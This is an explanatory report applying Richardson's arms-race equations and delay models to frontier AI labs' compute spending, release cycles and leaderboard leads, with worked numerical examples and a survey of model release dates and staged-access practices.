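# Release cycles, intelligence lags and overshoot in frontier AI competition

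## The question and Richardson's basic race model

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Training and running these models takes computing capacity (compute), which requires capital spending (capex) by labs and their suppliers on long-lived assets, mostly chips and data centres. A lab usually learns of a rival's move after a delay and then needs more time to respond. Governments that watch each other's AI industries face the same delays. The open question is whether these delays make the competition overshoot or swing, or whether spending would look much the same if everyone could respond at once.

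A lab may have to choose in 2026 how much compute to order for 2028, a decision Anthropic has described in some detail. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference in December 2025 that the company's need for compute had become a "cone of uncertainty". According to Fortune (2026), he explained that building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, and that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, a pace that would take it past $1 trillion by the time the new capacity opened. He would not order on that scale because, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if he bought compute for $1 trillion of revenue and took in $800 billion. Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei's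 Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026).

Ordering too little is also dangerous, since Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that staying at the frontier depends substantially on securing enough compute. The company cannot easily revise the order later. The Indian Express put its compute and chip commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045, most of which it cannot cancel. Observer gave $518 billion over a decade and reported that Anthropic owes about 80 percent of it whether or not customers use the capacity. Some contracts are more flexible. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reported that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX run into 2029, but that either side may cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

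When the lab decides, it cannot see all of its rivals' capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI races, models this as a lag before a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others and start to earn profits and create risk. So the lab sizes its 2028 order by the models its rivals have released, even though the order's value also depends partly on their unreleased ones.

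Three delays meet in this decision:

- The deployment lag is the time between a model existing inside a lab and rivals being able to see it; the related detection lag is the time between a rival changing course and others learning of it.
- The release cycle is the time between one lab's successive model releases.
- The commitment lag is the time between ordering compute and being able to use it.

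To find out what the delays do, one first needs a model of a race that has none.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to write down the causes of war as equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their place in the study of arms races with that of supply and demand curves in economics. There are two:

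dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Richardson took x and y to be the armaments of two hostile nations. For now, they stand for the compute of two labs. The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the rate at which the first lab's compute changes, and it is the sum of three terms.

The term ky is the reaction to the rival. If k is 0.3 per year and the rival has 100 units of compute, the first lab adds 30 units a year in response. The term −ax is self-restraint from cost, which grows with the amount a side already has to maintain. Richardson meant the fatigue and expense of maintaining defences, but Smith points out that the term could also represent bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a side adjusts towards a level it wants. These readings cannot be distinguished from an estimate of a alone. The term g is a standing grievance, a push to build that remains when both sides have nothing. If g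 and h are positive, two nations that disarm completely start arming again at once. Richardson let g be negative for a side that is content. For a lab, the natural counterpart of g is any reason to build that has nothing to do with the rival, such as customers waiting for capacity.

The race settles where both rates of change are zero. Solving the two equations gives

x₀ = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl),  y₀ = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl).

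Whether the two sides return to this point after a disturbance depends on one comparison. Suppose the first side holds one extra unit. The second side, left to adjust fully, ends up l/b units higher. That in turn raises the level the first side wants by (k/a) × (l/b). If this echo is smaller than the original unit, each round of reaction is weaker than the last and the disturbance dies away. If it is larger, each round feeds a bigger one. The settling point is therefore stable when

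ab > kl,

and unstable when ab is less than kl. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, gloss the condition as self-restraint outweighing mutual fear, and they also prove that a long enough delay can destroy stability even where it holds.

The condition does not depend on motives, since g and h do not appear in it. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, if reactions are strong enough that kl exceeds ab, two sides with no aggressive intent (g and h both negative) can still race, provided something pushes them above the settling point. Richardson concluded that people often mistake defensiveness for aggression.

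### The total and the gap

The model becomes much easier to read when the rivals are alike, with a = b and k = l. Adding the two equations gives the total, and subtracting them gives the gap:

d(x + y)/dt = −(a − k)(x + y) + (g + h)

d(x − y)/dt = −(a + k)(x − y) + (g − h)

The total x + y returns to its settling level at rate a − k. The gap x − y settles at rate a + k, to zero if the two sides have equal grievances and to a constant difference otherwise. A stronger reaction to the rival (a larger k) therefore makes the gap settle faster but makes the total return more slowly, or not at all if k ≥ a.

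If a = 0.5 and k = 0.3 per year, with g = h = 10, each lab settles at 50 units. Suppose the first lab then gains 10 extra units. After a year it has about 56 and its rival about 52, and after three years they have roughly 53 and 52. The gap closes at a rate of 0.8 per year, but the total returns to equilibrium at only 0.2, so someone watching only the lead would think the episode was over while both labs were still above 50.

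Richardson tested the equation for the total on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Their four defence budgets together rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. He plotted the yearly increase against the size of the total and got four points close to a straight line, with a slope of about 0.73 per year and zero growth at a total of roughly £195 million. The slope estimates k − a, so a positive value means an unstable race. The excess over £195 million grew from about £4 million to £94 million in four years.

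This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on four points from one episode. It also uses only the total, which cannot show whether either alliance was reacting to the other. Smith notes that budgets would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry drove its own spending, or if both sides were responding to a third party. Richardson knew of wars that no arms race had preceded.

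He also considered a rival who reacts only to the difference between the two levels, so that ky becomes K(y − x). For equal sides, the total returns to equilibrium at rate a, whatever the value of K, and the gap closes at rate a + 2K, so the race is always stable. Richardson rejected this version as a full account because arms races do happen. It still matters for AI because a lab that only tries to catch the leader may look the same on a leaderboard as one that builds in proportion to its rivals' levels, but the total would behave very differently in the two cases.

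When a and b or k and l differ, the total and the gap no longer evolve independently, though the general condition ab > kl still decides stability. Smith mentions that three countries can form an unstable group even when every pair among them is stable, and the numbers above give an example. With three equal labs, each reacting at 0.3 to each of the others, the total returns to equilibrium at rate 0.5 − 0.6. This rate is negative, so the total moves away from equilibrium, although any two of the labs would settle. The AI industry has more than two frontier labs, so stability between two of them is weak evidence that the whole field is stable.

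### Overshoot, oscillation, instability and over-investment

Commentary on AI spending often runs these four words together, and they describe different things.

A quantity overshoots when it passes the level at which it would settle. If the labs that settle at 50 start at 40 and 90, the first reacts to its larger rival, passes 50 within a year, peaks near 56 after about three years, and then drifts back down. The starting positions cause this overshoot, since the example has no delay. Delay can also cause overshoot, as when a lab keeps ordering compute because its earlier orders have not yet arrived. So the fact that a lab has more compute than it will keep does not prove that late information caused the excess.

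Oscillation means repeated swings above and below the settling level. For example, a lab's compute might run 60, 44, 53, 49 around a settling level of 50, with swings that die out, or 60, 40, 60, 40, with swings that persist. Richardson's equations cannot produce either pattern. The two rates that govern their solutions are always real numbers, because the quantity under the square root, (a − b)² + 4kl, is never negative. As a result, each side's level can cross its settling point at most once. Repeated swings in an AI race would have to come from something missing from the basic model.

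A race is unstable if it does not return to its settling level after a disturbance. If k rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in the example while a stays at 0.5, the total's distance from its settling point grows smoothly by 10 percent a year. The gap between the labs closes faster than before, so they draw level as both move away from the settling point. Growing swings are also unstable, but a race can be unstable without swings.

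Over-investment means building more than is efficient for all parties together, whether or not any delay is involved. Suppose the two labs build smoothly up to 50 and stay there, but would have had the same customers and served them just as well at 30 each. The extra 20 at each lab is over-investment, even though the race is stable and never overshot. The usual model for this is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither armed. Richardson's equations include costs only as something that slows building, and they assign no benefit to any level, so they cannot show whether 50 is too much. Deciding that requires a separate judgement of what the compute is worth to users as well as to the labs.

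### Reading the model for AI

Richardson called his equations a description of what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Each side responds mechanically to the other's present level by a fixed rule, without forecasting or trying to influence its rival. Amodei did stop to think when he refused to order for $1 trillion of revenue, and a lab that expects a rival's next model may build before that model exists. Equations of this form can sometimes be consistent with calculation, since Smith cites work from 1975 that derived them from optimal strategies in a nuclear war. But people who calculate will change k and a when circumstances change, and both are constants in Richardson's equations.

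Smith reports that surveys find limited evidence for stable Richardson-type equations in military spending. India and Pakistan were among the better cases between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. The model is useful for working out what follows from a given set of reactions, but it is poor at forecasting what any particular pair of rivals will do. Researchers still apply its central idea to AI. For example, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats the capabilities of AI-equipped attackers and defenders as quantities that evolve together in an arms race.

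Before the equations can apply to frontier labs, x and y also have to be redefined as deviations from a growing trend, because neither AI capability nor compute settles at a fixed level. For example, x can be the logarithm of the ratio of one lab's compute to its trend value, with y defined the same way for the other lab. Then x = 0 means the lab is on trend and a negative x means it is behind, whereas negative compute would be meaningless. Richardson did something similar when he reinterpreted his own variables as defence budgets minus exports to the other side, and later researchers have often used the logarithm of military spending or its share of national income. If both labs share a trend, x − y is the logarithm of the ratio of their compute, and x + y measures how far the two together are ahead of or behind the trend.

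On this reading, a lab can overshoot and return to trend without its compute ever shrinking. Suppose the trend doubles every year and a lab stands 20 percent above it. If the lab is back on trend a year later, its compute has still grown by two-thirds. The correction appears as a period of slower growth, so an observer who waits for capacity to fall will miss it.

The weakness of measuring overshoot against a trend is that the analyst has to choose the trend. A trend fitted to the labs' past spending includes whatever the race has already added, so that spending counts as normal. The same data centres would be well above a trend based on customer demand if the labs had built ahead of demand, and on the trend if demand had kept pace. Two analysts who agree on every compute figure can therefore disagree about overshoot solely because they chose different trends.

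## How delayed and stepwise responses change the model

In Richardson's equations each lab responds continuously to both labs' current positions, which is why the solutions cannot oscillate. Real labs act on older information, often at intervals. The equations can include this in four simple ways: every response can be delayed, only information about the rival can be delayed, the labs can adjust together at fixed intervals, or they can take turns. How much delay a race can tolerate depends heavily on which of these applies.

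To keep the cases comparable, the worked example assumes two equal labs with a = 1.0 and k = 0.6 per year, and measures x and y from the settling level so that the grievance terms drop out. With no delay, the gap between the labs closes at a rate of 1.6 a year and their total returns to the settling level at 0.4 a year, so the race is stable. These values are illustrative, and the calculations are this reference's own.

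### Every response comes late

Hill (1978), in *A Time Lagged Arms Race Model*, put a single delay T into both terms of each equation. Faria and Martynyuk think he may have been the first to do so. The first lab's equation becomes

dx/dt = ky(t − T) − ax(t − T) + g,

where y(t − T) is the rival's level T years ago. The second lab's equation has the same form. Each lab works from an old figure for its rival and an equally old figure for itself. Subtracting and adding the two equations gives one equation for the gap D and one for the total S:

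dD/dt = −(a + k) D(t − T)

dS/dt = −(a − k) S(t − T)

In both, a quantity corrects itself at a rate r based on its value T years ago. *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a non-delay term* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2016) gives π/2, about 1.57, as the exact limit on rT below which the quantity returns to its settling level. If rT is below 1/e, about 0.37, it returns without swinging. Between the two values, it overshoots and the swings die out.

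The gap corrects at rate a + k and the total at rate a − k. Since a + k is larger, the gap overshoots and becomes unstable at shorter delays than the total does. In the example, the gap overshoots once the delay exceeds 0.23 years and becomes unstable past 0.98 years. The total overshoots only past 0.92 years and stays stable up to 3.9 years. Two labs with a delay of one year could therefore trade the lead in growing swings while their combined compute returned to trend.

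A half-year delay shows how the overshoot happens. Suppose one lab suddenly gains a lead of 10 units. For half a year neither lab responds, and the lead stays at 10. Over the next half-year both respond to that lead of 10, so the actual lead shrinks at 16 units a year, to 2 by the end of the first year. It reaches zero after about 1.14 years, but both labs are still using figures from half a year earlier. They keep responding as if the first lab were ahead until about 1.64 years, when the second lab leads by 3. The first lab then regains the lead, but by less than 1 unit.

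At the stability limit, the swings stay the same size and a full cycle lasts 4T, so the labs are responding to the gap as it stood a quarter of a cycle earlier. They correct hardest as the gap passes through zero and stop correcting as it reaches its opposite peak. With the example's limit of 0.98 years, a full cycle would take 3.9 years, and the lead would change hands about every two years.

Faria and Martynyuk recalculated the critical delay and found that Hill's published value was three times too high. In the example, his condition would allow any delay up to 2.9 years, but with a two-year delay the gap would grow nearly sixfold with each swing of just under seven years. Faria and Martynyuk also prove that stability does not return at longer delays.

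Their formula also covers unequal rivals. The gap and the total then no longer separate cleanly, but the pattern that loses stability first still has the two sides moving in opposite directions. In one of their examples, one side rises by six units as the other falls by one. This pattern is a weighted version of the gap, so the lead still becomes unstable before the overall level does, even when the labs are not identical.

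Delay also changes the effect of self-restraint, a. In Richardson's original equations, raising a always makes the race more stable. With every response a year late and k = 0.6, the race is stable only if a lies between 0.6 and 0.97. Above that range, each lab corrects so strongly on old figures that it overshoots its target. The same limit means that the more strongly labs react to their rivals, the less delay the race can have and stay stable. Faria and Martynyuk leave for future research whether more aggressive countries have less "right to think slowly", but their own formula implies that they do in this version of the model.

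### Only the view of the rival comes late

A lab usually knows more about itself than about its rivals. It can see its own bills and its own idle chips today, while a rival's unreleased model may stay hidden for months. To represent this, apply the delay only to the rival's level:

dx/dt = −ax(t) + ky(t − T) + g

Polyanin, Sorokin and Zhurov, in their textbook *Delay Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations* (2024), write that delay "as a rule" narrows the range of conditions under which solutions are stable. This equation is an exception, since the race is stable for every value of T if a exceeds k.

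Suppose neither lab has ever been more than 10 units from its settling level. If one lab reaches 10, its own restraint pulls it back at 10 units a year. However old its information about the rival is, it describes a position the rival once held, which was at most 10 units from the rival's settling level. The push from the rival is therefore at most 6 units a year, so the lab moves back towards its settling level.

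The lecture notes *Delay Differential Equations* prove the result for a single equation with one immediate and one delayed term. The proof tracks the square of the present deviation plus a weighted sum of the squared deviations over the last delay period. This quantity never rises when the immediate pull back is at least as strong as the delayed term. The notes set the delay to one, but the proof covers any delay because time can be measured in units of the delay. The equations for the gap and the total both have this form, so a > k is enough for both.

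*Analysis and Applications of Delay Differential Equations in Biology and Medicine* (2017), a review, describes a similar result for two species competing for the same resources. The model includes delays in how fast each species reproduces and in the harm each does to the other. Under the review's conditions, the equilibrium between them is locally stable however long the delays are.

For labs that differ, *Sub-homogeneous positive monotone systems are insensitive to heterogeneous time-varying delays* (2014) gives a theorem about linear systems in which a higher level on one side can only push the other side up, as in Richardson's model. Such a system is stable with delays exactly when it is stable without them, even if the delays differ between the two sides and change over time, provided they never exceed some maximum. Richardson's original condition, ab > kl, is therefore still necessary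 and sufficient for stability when each lab sees the other late.

This last point is useful because secrecy varies. A lab may release one model at once and keep the next internal for half a year. In systems without the special structure, a varying delay can be worse than a constant one. *Delay-Independent Stability of Nonlinear Delay Differential Equations via Isospectral Reduction* (2025) gives an example of a system that is stable at every fixed delay up to 2 but unstable under a varying delay. Information also arrives in pieces, some immediately and some much later. For a single quantity such as the gap, *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* (2014) finds that the spread of delays affects stability only if the delayed response is stronger than the immediate one.

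Seeing a rival's progress late can still cause overshoot, and it slows recovery. In the example, the gap overshoots once the delay exceeds about 0.41 years. With a one-year delay, a sudden lead of 10 turns into a deficit of about 1 after two and a quarter years, and the deficit then dies away. If every response were a year late, the same lead would turn into a deficit of 11, and each later swing would be about 5 percent larger than the last. With a one-year delay in seeing the rival, the total recovers at a rate of about 0.24 a year instead of 0.40.

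If each lab sees its rival's level without delay but responds late to its own, the race becomes unstable once that delay exceeds 1.16 years. The total becomes unstable first, while the gap stays stable up to 2.8 years. A lab with no rival would also become unstable if it corrected itself more than 1.57 years late. Unlike late sight of a rival, late self-correction can therefore destabilise a race by itself. Adding late sight to late self-correction cuts the limit from 1.16 to 0.98 years, but most of the effect comes from the self-correction.

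The distinction is easy to miss when a lab reacts only to the difference between itself and its rival. If it compares its own present level with an old figure for the rival, the comparison strengthens its immediate restraint, and the race is stable at any delay. But if it relies on a late leaderboard that shows both labs as they were, its view of itself is late as well. If it then responds to the difference at a rate K of 1.0 a year, with a still at 1.0, the gap becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 1.2 years.

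### Does a slow reaction make peace impossible?

Faria and Martynyuk draw the political conclusion that there is a reaction time "beyond which peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it". Their mathematics is sound for the equations they study, in which self-restraint and the reaction to the rival are both delayed by the same time T.

They interpret T as the time needed for "intelligence, parliamentary debates, and factory construction". These delays affect different terms of the model. Slow intelligence delays a country's view of its rival, which alone never destroys stability in Richardson's model. Debates and construction can delay a country's response to its own level of arms, and that delay can destabilize the model. They note that other stability methods mostly rely on undelayed self-restraint to control the effect of the delays, but they do not apply this distinction to their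 conclusion about peace.

The phrase "even if both sides desire it" is also too strong, because the critical delay depends on a and k, and a country that wants peace can change how strongly it reacts. With every response two years late, the example race is unstable, but a race with a = 0.5 and k = 0.2 would be stable. Their result rules out a settled race only between sides that are slow and keep reacting strongly.

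"Peace" here means only that the two levels return to their settling point. Past the threshold, that point is unstable, but nothing in the equations corresponds to war. For AI labs, the equivalent of a broken peace would be compute that keeps swinging around its trend.

### Both labs adjust at the same time

Labs do not adjust continuously. A lab may set its plans when it releases a model or agrees its annual budget, and then mostly follow them until the next occasion. Suppose both labs do this at the same moment, every H years, with up-to-date information. Each sets its rate of building from the two levels it sees and keeps to that rate for the whole interval. From one occasion to the next,

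new gap = [1 − H(a + k)] × old gap.

If H(a + k) is below 1, the gap shrinks without changing sign. At 1, it closes in one step. Above 1, it overshoots and the follower becomes the leader. Above 2, each new gap is larger than the last. The total follows the same rule with a − k in place of a + k, so the gap again becomes unstable first. Berezansky and Braverman give the one-variable version as an example and find the same stability limit of 2. In the worked example, the gap overshoots when the labs wait more than 0.625 years between adjustments and becomes unstable when they wait more than 1.25 years.

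A yearly cycle is therefore stable in the example, while a constant delay of one year was not. The labs start each cycle with fresh information that ages until the next one, so it is half a year old on average, which makes a release cycle less harmful than a constant delay of the same length.

The two kinds of delay can also combine. If the labs adjust together but each uses figures from the previous occasion for both itself and its rival, the stability limit halves, from 1.25 years to 0.625. If only the figure for the rival is one cycle old, the limit stays at 1.25. As in the continuous model, seeing the rival late does not lower the limit, but it does change which quantity becomes unstable there, from the gap to the total.

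In *A critique of the Richardson equations*, Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017) also examined an incremental version of the model and one with random disturbances, and they too found that the model's stability properties changed.

Berezansky and Braverman show that additional immediate self-correction can destabilize a process that is corrected in steps, as a lab's planning may be. They start with a stable case, in which a quantity corrects itself once per period and goes from 10 to −8. Then they add a strong immediate restraint that operates only during the first quarter or so of each period. The restraint brings the quantity to zero, but the correction planned at the start of the period keeps running, and the quantity ends up at −13.4. The swings now grow each period. With a weaker restraint added for the rest of the period, they still grow by about 12 percent each time.

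A lab could make the same mistake by responding to a rival's lead with an emergency programme while leaving its existing expansion plan in place. The problem comes from adding corrections in bursts without revising the underlying plan. Constant, immediate restraint does not cause it in the model with a fixed delay.

### The labs take turns

Now suppose the labs still adjust once every H years, but one moves first and the second sees the result before moving. Each move is still a full H years' worth of adjustment. This version is stable if Ha is below 2 and k is below a. The limit on H no longer depends on the reaction k, so the example race is stable for intervals up to 2 years instead of 1.25.

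Taking turns helps because the second lab responds only to the gap that remains after the first has moved. When the labs move together, the leader slows down and the follower speeds up, each by the full amount its own rule requires and without accounting for the other's change, so they correct the same gap twice.

The table starts with one lab 5 units above its settling level and the other 5 units below, a gap of 10. In the last column, the follower moves first. A negative number means the lead has changed hands.

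| Step | Together, every 0.5 years | Together, every year | Together, every 1.5 years | In turn, every 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | −6.0 | −14.0 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 19.6 | −1.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −2.2 | −27.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 38.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −53.8 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 75.3 | 0.0 |

The two columns for 1.5 years differ only in whether the labs move together or take turns. Taking turns does not remove overshoot, since the lead still changes hands at the first step. But repeated swings begin only at intervals above about 1.1 years, compared with 0.625 years when the labs move together.

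Turn-taking does not stabilize a race in which k exceeds a, because the total grows even with no delay. All four versions are also unstable for three labs like those in the example, because each lab's combined reaction to the other two would be 1.2, against a restraint of 1.0.

Actual release schedules lie between the two stepwise versions. Labs are closer to taking turns when they answer each other's releases within weeks, and closer to moving together when they plan a year's compute in the same budget season. A single lab might do both, releasing models at different times from its rivals but setting its budget at the same time. The record of release dates can help show whether releases are staggered.

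### What limits do to growing swings

In a linear model, an unstable swing grows forever. The gap in the table, which is 75 units after six steps, would be over 500 after twelve. Real labs run into limits well before that, such as the supply of chips or the patience of investors. These limits determine what an unstable race looks like.

Suppose the two labs adjust together every 1.5 years, as in the unstable column of the table, but neither can change its level by more than 8 units in one interval. The gap then runs 10, −6, 8.4, −7.6, 8.4, −7.6, and keeps alternating between the last two values. The race is still unstable because it never settles, but the cap on building holds the swings at a constant size. If the lead changes hands regularly and the swings don't grow, the race could be an unstable one limited by chip supply.

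A limit can also work gradually. The *Delay Differential Equations* notes analyse an equation in which a quantity corrects itself late, at a rate of 1, and also faces an immediate restraint proportional to its cube. The restraint is negligible for small deviations, so the equation still loses stability at a delay of π/2. At longer delays, the restraint stops the swings from growing indefinitely. Just past the threshold, their size grows from zero roughly with the square root of the excess delay, so they widen quickly at first. A delay of 1.60, which is 0.03 past the threshold, gives swings of about 0.2 either side of the settling point. A delay of 1.69, only about 6 percent longer, gives swings of about 0.4.

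Not every departure from the linear model limits the swings. Faria and Martynyuk describe two ways their race can lose stability. In the soft case, stable cycles appear around the settling point, and the two sides keep swinging within a bounded range. In the hard case, the cycles are unstable and cannot contain a growing swing. When the delay is just below its critical value in this case, small disturbances still die out but a large enough one keeps growing, so a race can look stable until a big shock arrives.

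Which case applies depends on how the reactions change far from the settling point. Faria and Martynyuk suggest that the soft case is likely if hostility levels off as arsenals become very large, and the hard case is likely if it accelerates. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a lab that falls far behind reacts more or less strongly per unit of gap. It might run out of money and react less, or it might conclude that a rival is about to gain a permanent advantage and stake everything on catching up. Ordinary gaps give little evidence either way, since the two cases differ only when the gap is unusually large.

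### Applying the thresholds to AI

Nobody appears to have measured a or k for frontier labs, so the limits in years don't carry over to them. The model sets a limit on the product of delay and reaction speed. If both a and k were a quarter of the example values, the limit on delay when every response comes late would be 3.9 years, which is longer than the one to two years that Amodei gave for building and reserving a data centre. If both were four times as large, the limit would be about three months, and almost any delay in the industry would exceed it.

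In principle, we could estimate the two rates from what happens after a sudden change in the lead. With no delay, the speed at which the gap closes gives a + k, and the speed at which the total returns to trend gives a − k. The gap is easier to observe, because the total has to be measured against a chosen trend. The method assumes that labs react to each other, and that the rates stay constant while the labs learn, raise money and try to anticipate each other's next move.

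It is equally uncertain which version of the model applies. That depends partly on whether a lab counts compute that it has ordered but not yet received. If it does, its self-restraint can work at once, even though the data centres open years later. If it counts only the capacity it is running, its self-restraint is delayed by the whole commitment lag.

Even clean data on the gap would not be enough to tell stepwise responses from delayed ones. Suppose the lead changed hands once a year and shrank by 40 percent each time. Two labs adjusting together every year with a + k = 1.6 would produce this pattern. So would two labs adjusting continuously with a + k of about 2.5, if their information about both labs were about 0.45 years old. The interval between adjustments in the first case could grow by a quarter, to 1.25 years, before the race became unstable, while the delay in the second could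 grow by a little over a third, to 0.62 years.

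## How often labs release models and whether they react to each other

Release dates are public, so the release cycle is the easiest delay to measure. From August 2025 to November 2026, OpenAI released a new top model about every eight weeks, and Anthropic did so slightly more often. The table includes only each lab's top models.

| Lab | Models counted | Days between releases | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
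| OpenAI | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6 Astra, 6.2 Astra | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77, 56, 75 | 56 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | 75, 111, 73, 70, 42, 12, 45, 39, 21, 48 | 47 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (three versions), 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 4 Argon, 4 Carbon | 36, 30, 166, 93, 236, 28 | 65 |
| xAI (to July 2026) | Grok 3, 4, 4.20, 4.3, 4.5 | 91, 223, 59, 82 | 87 |

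The release dates up to July 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the October and November releases. 9to5Mac and Reuters reported the launches of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

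Anthropic sped up the most. The median interval between its releases fell from 74 days over the first four intervals to about 40 days over the last six. Google went 236 days without a new top model but kept releasing lighter Flash models. The pace did not slow in the autumn. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba together released eight models between 9 and 18 November.

How often labs release models depends on what counts as a release. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, includes lighter models and finds 44 releases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between January and 18 November, or about one a week. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) estimates release intervals from benchmark results. It leaves out benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-1, which gains about six results a month, because developers submit variants there far more often than labs release flagships.

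### Who has held the lead

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus up to June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, for OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

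The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands" 17 times, which is misleading if read as changes of company. A later edition of Epoch's scores also shows 17 new leading models, but in eight cases one OpenAI model replaced another, so the leading company changed nine times. Between September 2024 and 9 June 2026, OpenAI led more than 90 percent of the time, in three stretches of six to seven months, and each of Google's two leads lasted 23 days or less.

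Some of these changes are too small to mean much, because the 90 percent confidence interval around each score is about six points wide. Epoch counts any rise in the estimated score as a new lead, and GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by 0.3 points. Whether the latest change happened depends on when Epoch ran the calculation. In the edition behind its count of 17, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. ProPakistani reported Fable 5 ahead by 161 to 160, Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and Epoch's later edition has it ahead by 162.5 to 161.7.

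### What sets the interval

Labs take much longer to make a model than they leave between releases. The training data for GPT-6.2 Astra ends on 18 May 2026, according to TecAdmin, and OpenAI released the model 183 days later. In between, it released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models. Labs evidently prepare several models at once, so a lab that releases every eight weeks may still need half a year or more to train and release a new model in response to a rival.

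Reinforcement learning helps make short intervals between releases possible. A lab first pre-trains a base model to predict text, which takes a very large amount of compute. It can then train that base on tasks with checkable answers, rewarding success, and repeat this second step with new tasks to produce further versions. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, and noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these changes caused the faster growth.

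Models may also be speeding up the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that using GPT-5.3-Codex to help build itself had dramatically accelerated the company's releases, according to a translation in Deep News' *AI Programming Battle Ignites as OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously Launch New Models*. He said this on launch day, when he had a product to promote.

New hardware probably matters more for generations than for versions. A much larger pre-training run has to wait through the commitment lag for a larger cluster, while further reinforcement learning on an existing base model can use clusters that are already running.

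Labs also have a commercial reason to release often. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5 times between 20 April and 22 November 2026, while all requests per user rose 1.4 times. OpenAI released three model families in that period. Usage also grew faster in the departments whose kind of work improved most with GPT-5.6, but the correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, which could easily arise by chance.

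Labs release models so often that the public record looks nearly continuous. At Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year, a seven-week lead is a step of about two points, which is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. In the stepwise version of the model, the release cycle is too short to cause swings by itself. With a 56-day interval, two labs adjusting together would overshoot only if they closed gaps about four times as fast as in the worked example.

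The underlying process is still stepwise, because labs pre-train new base models only occasionally and order compute in large blocks. According to *AI #197*, a December 2026 newsletter by thezvi, OpenAI shared the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of its base models over time and suggested it as a gauge for pacing the frontier. This data could make the steps between base models visible.

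### A release is a move and a disclosure

A release wins customers and shows rivals what the lab can do, but these two effects can happen on different days. Epoch AI dates the publication of OpenAI's o3 to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025. For the 117 days in between, rivals knew that o3 existed and roughly how good it was, but they could not test it and OpenAI could not sell it through its API.

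*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models open-weight releases, proposes recording four dates for each AI model: announcement, hosted access, publication of its weights, and use by particular groups. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. The Chinese lab Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and offered hosted access on 16 July 2026, then published the weights eleven days later. Rivals could test Kimi K3 from the first day but could not build on it until the weights were published.

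Labs increasingly give some users a model before others. FORSMILE's Japanese newsletter *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026) reports that Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 for selected cyber defenders only, with plans to widen access to trusted partners. Google also put the model through voluntary US government testing before making it generally available on 10 November, 13 days after the announcement.

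Other restrictions have no announced end. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has verified and to some security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers after the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

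The case for such previews is that defenders can fix software before attackers get the same tool. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a lab that can give its newest model to defenders alone, leaving attackers one generation behind. Across five models up to Claude Mythos Preview, how this compared with a public release depended far more on the capability gap between generations than on the absolute level of capability. By that logic, previews achieve less when models come out closer together and improve less each time.

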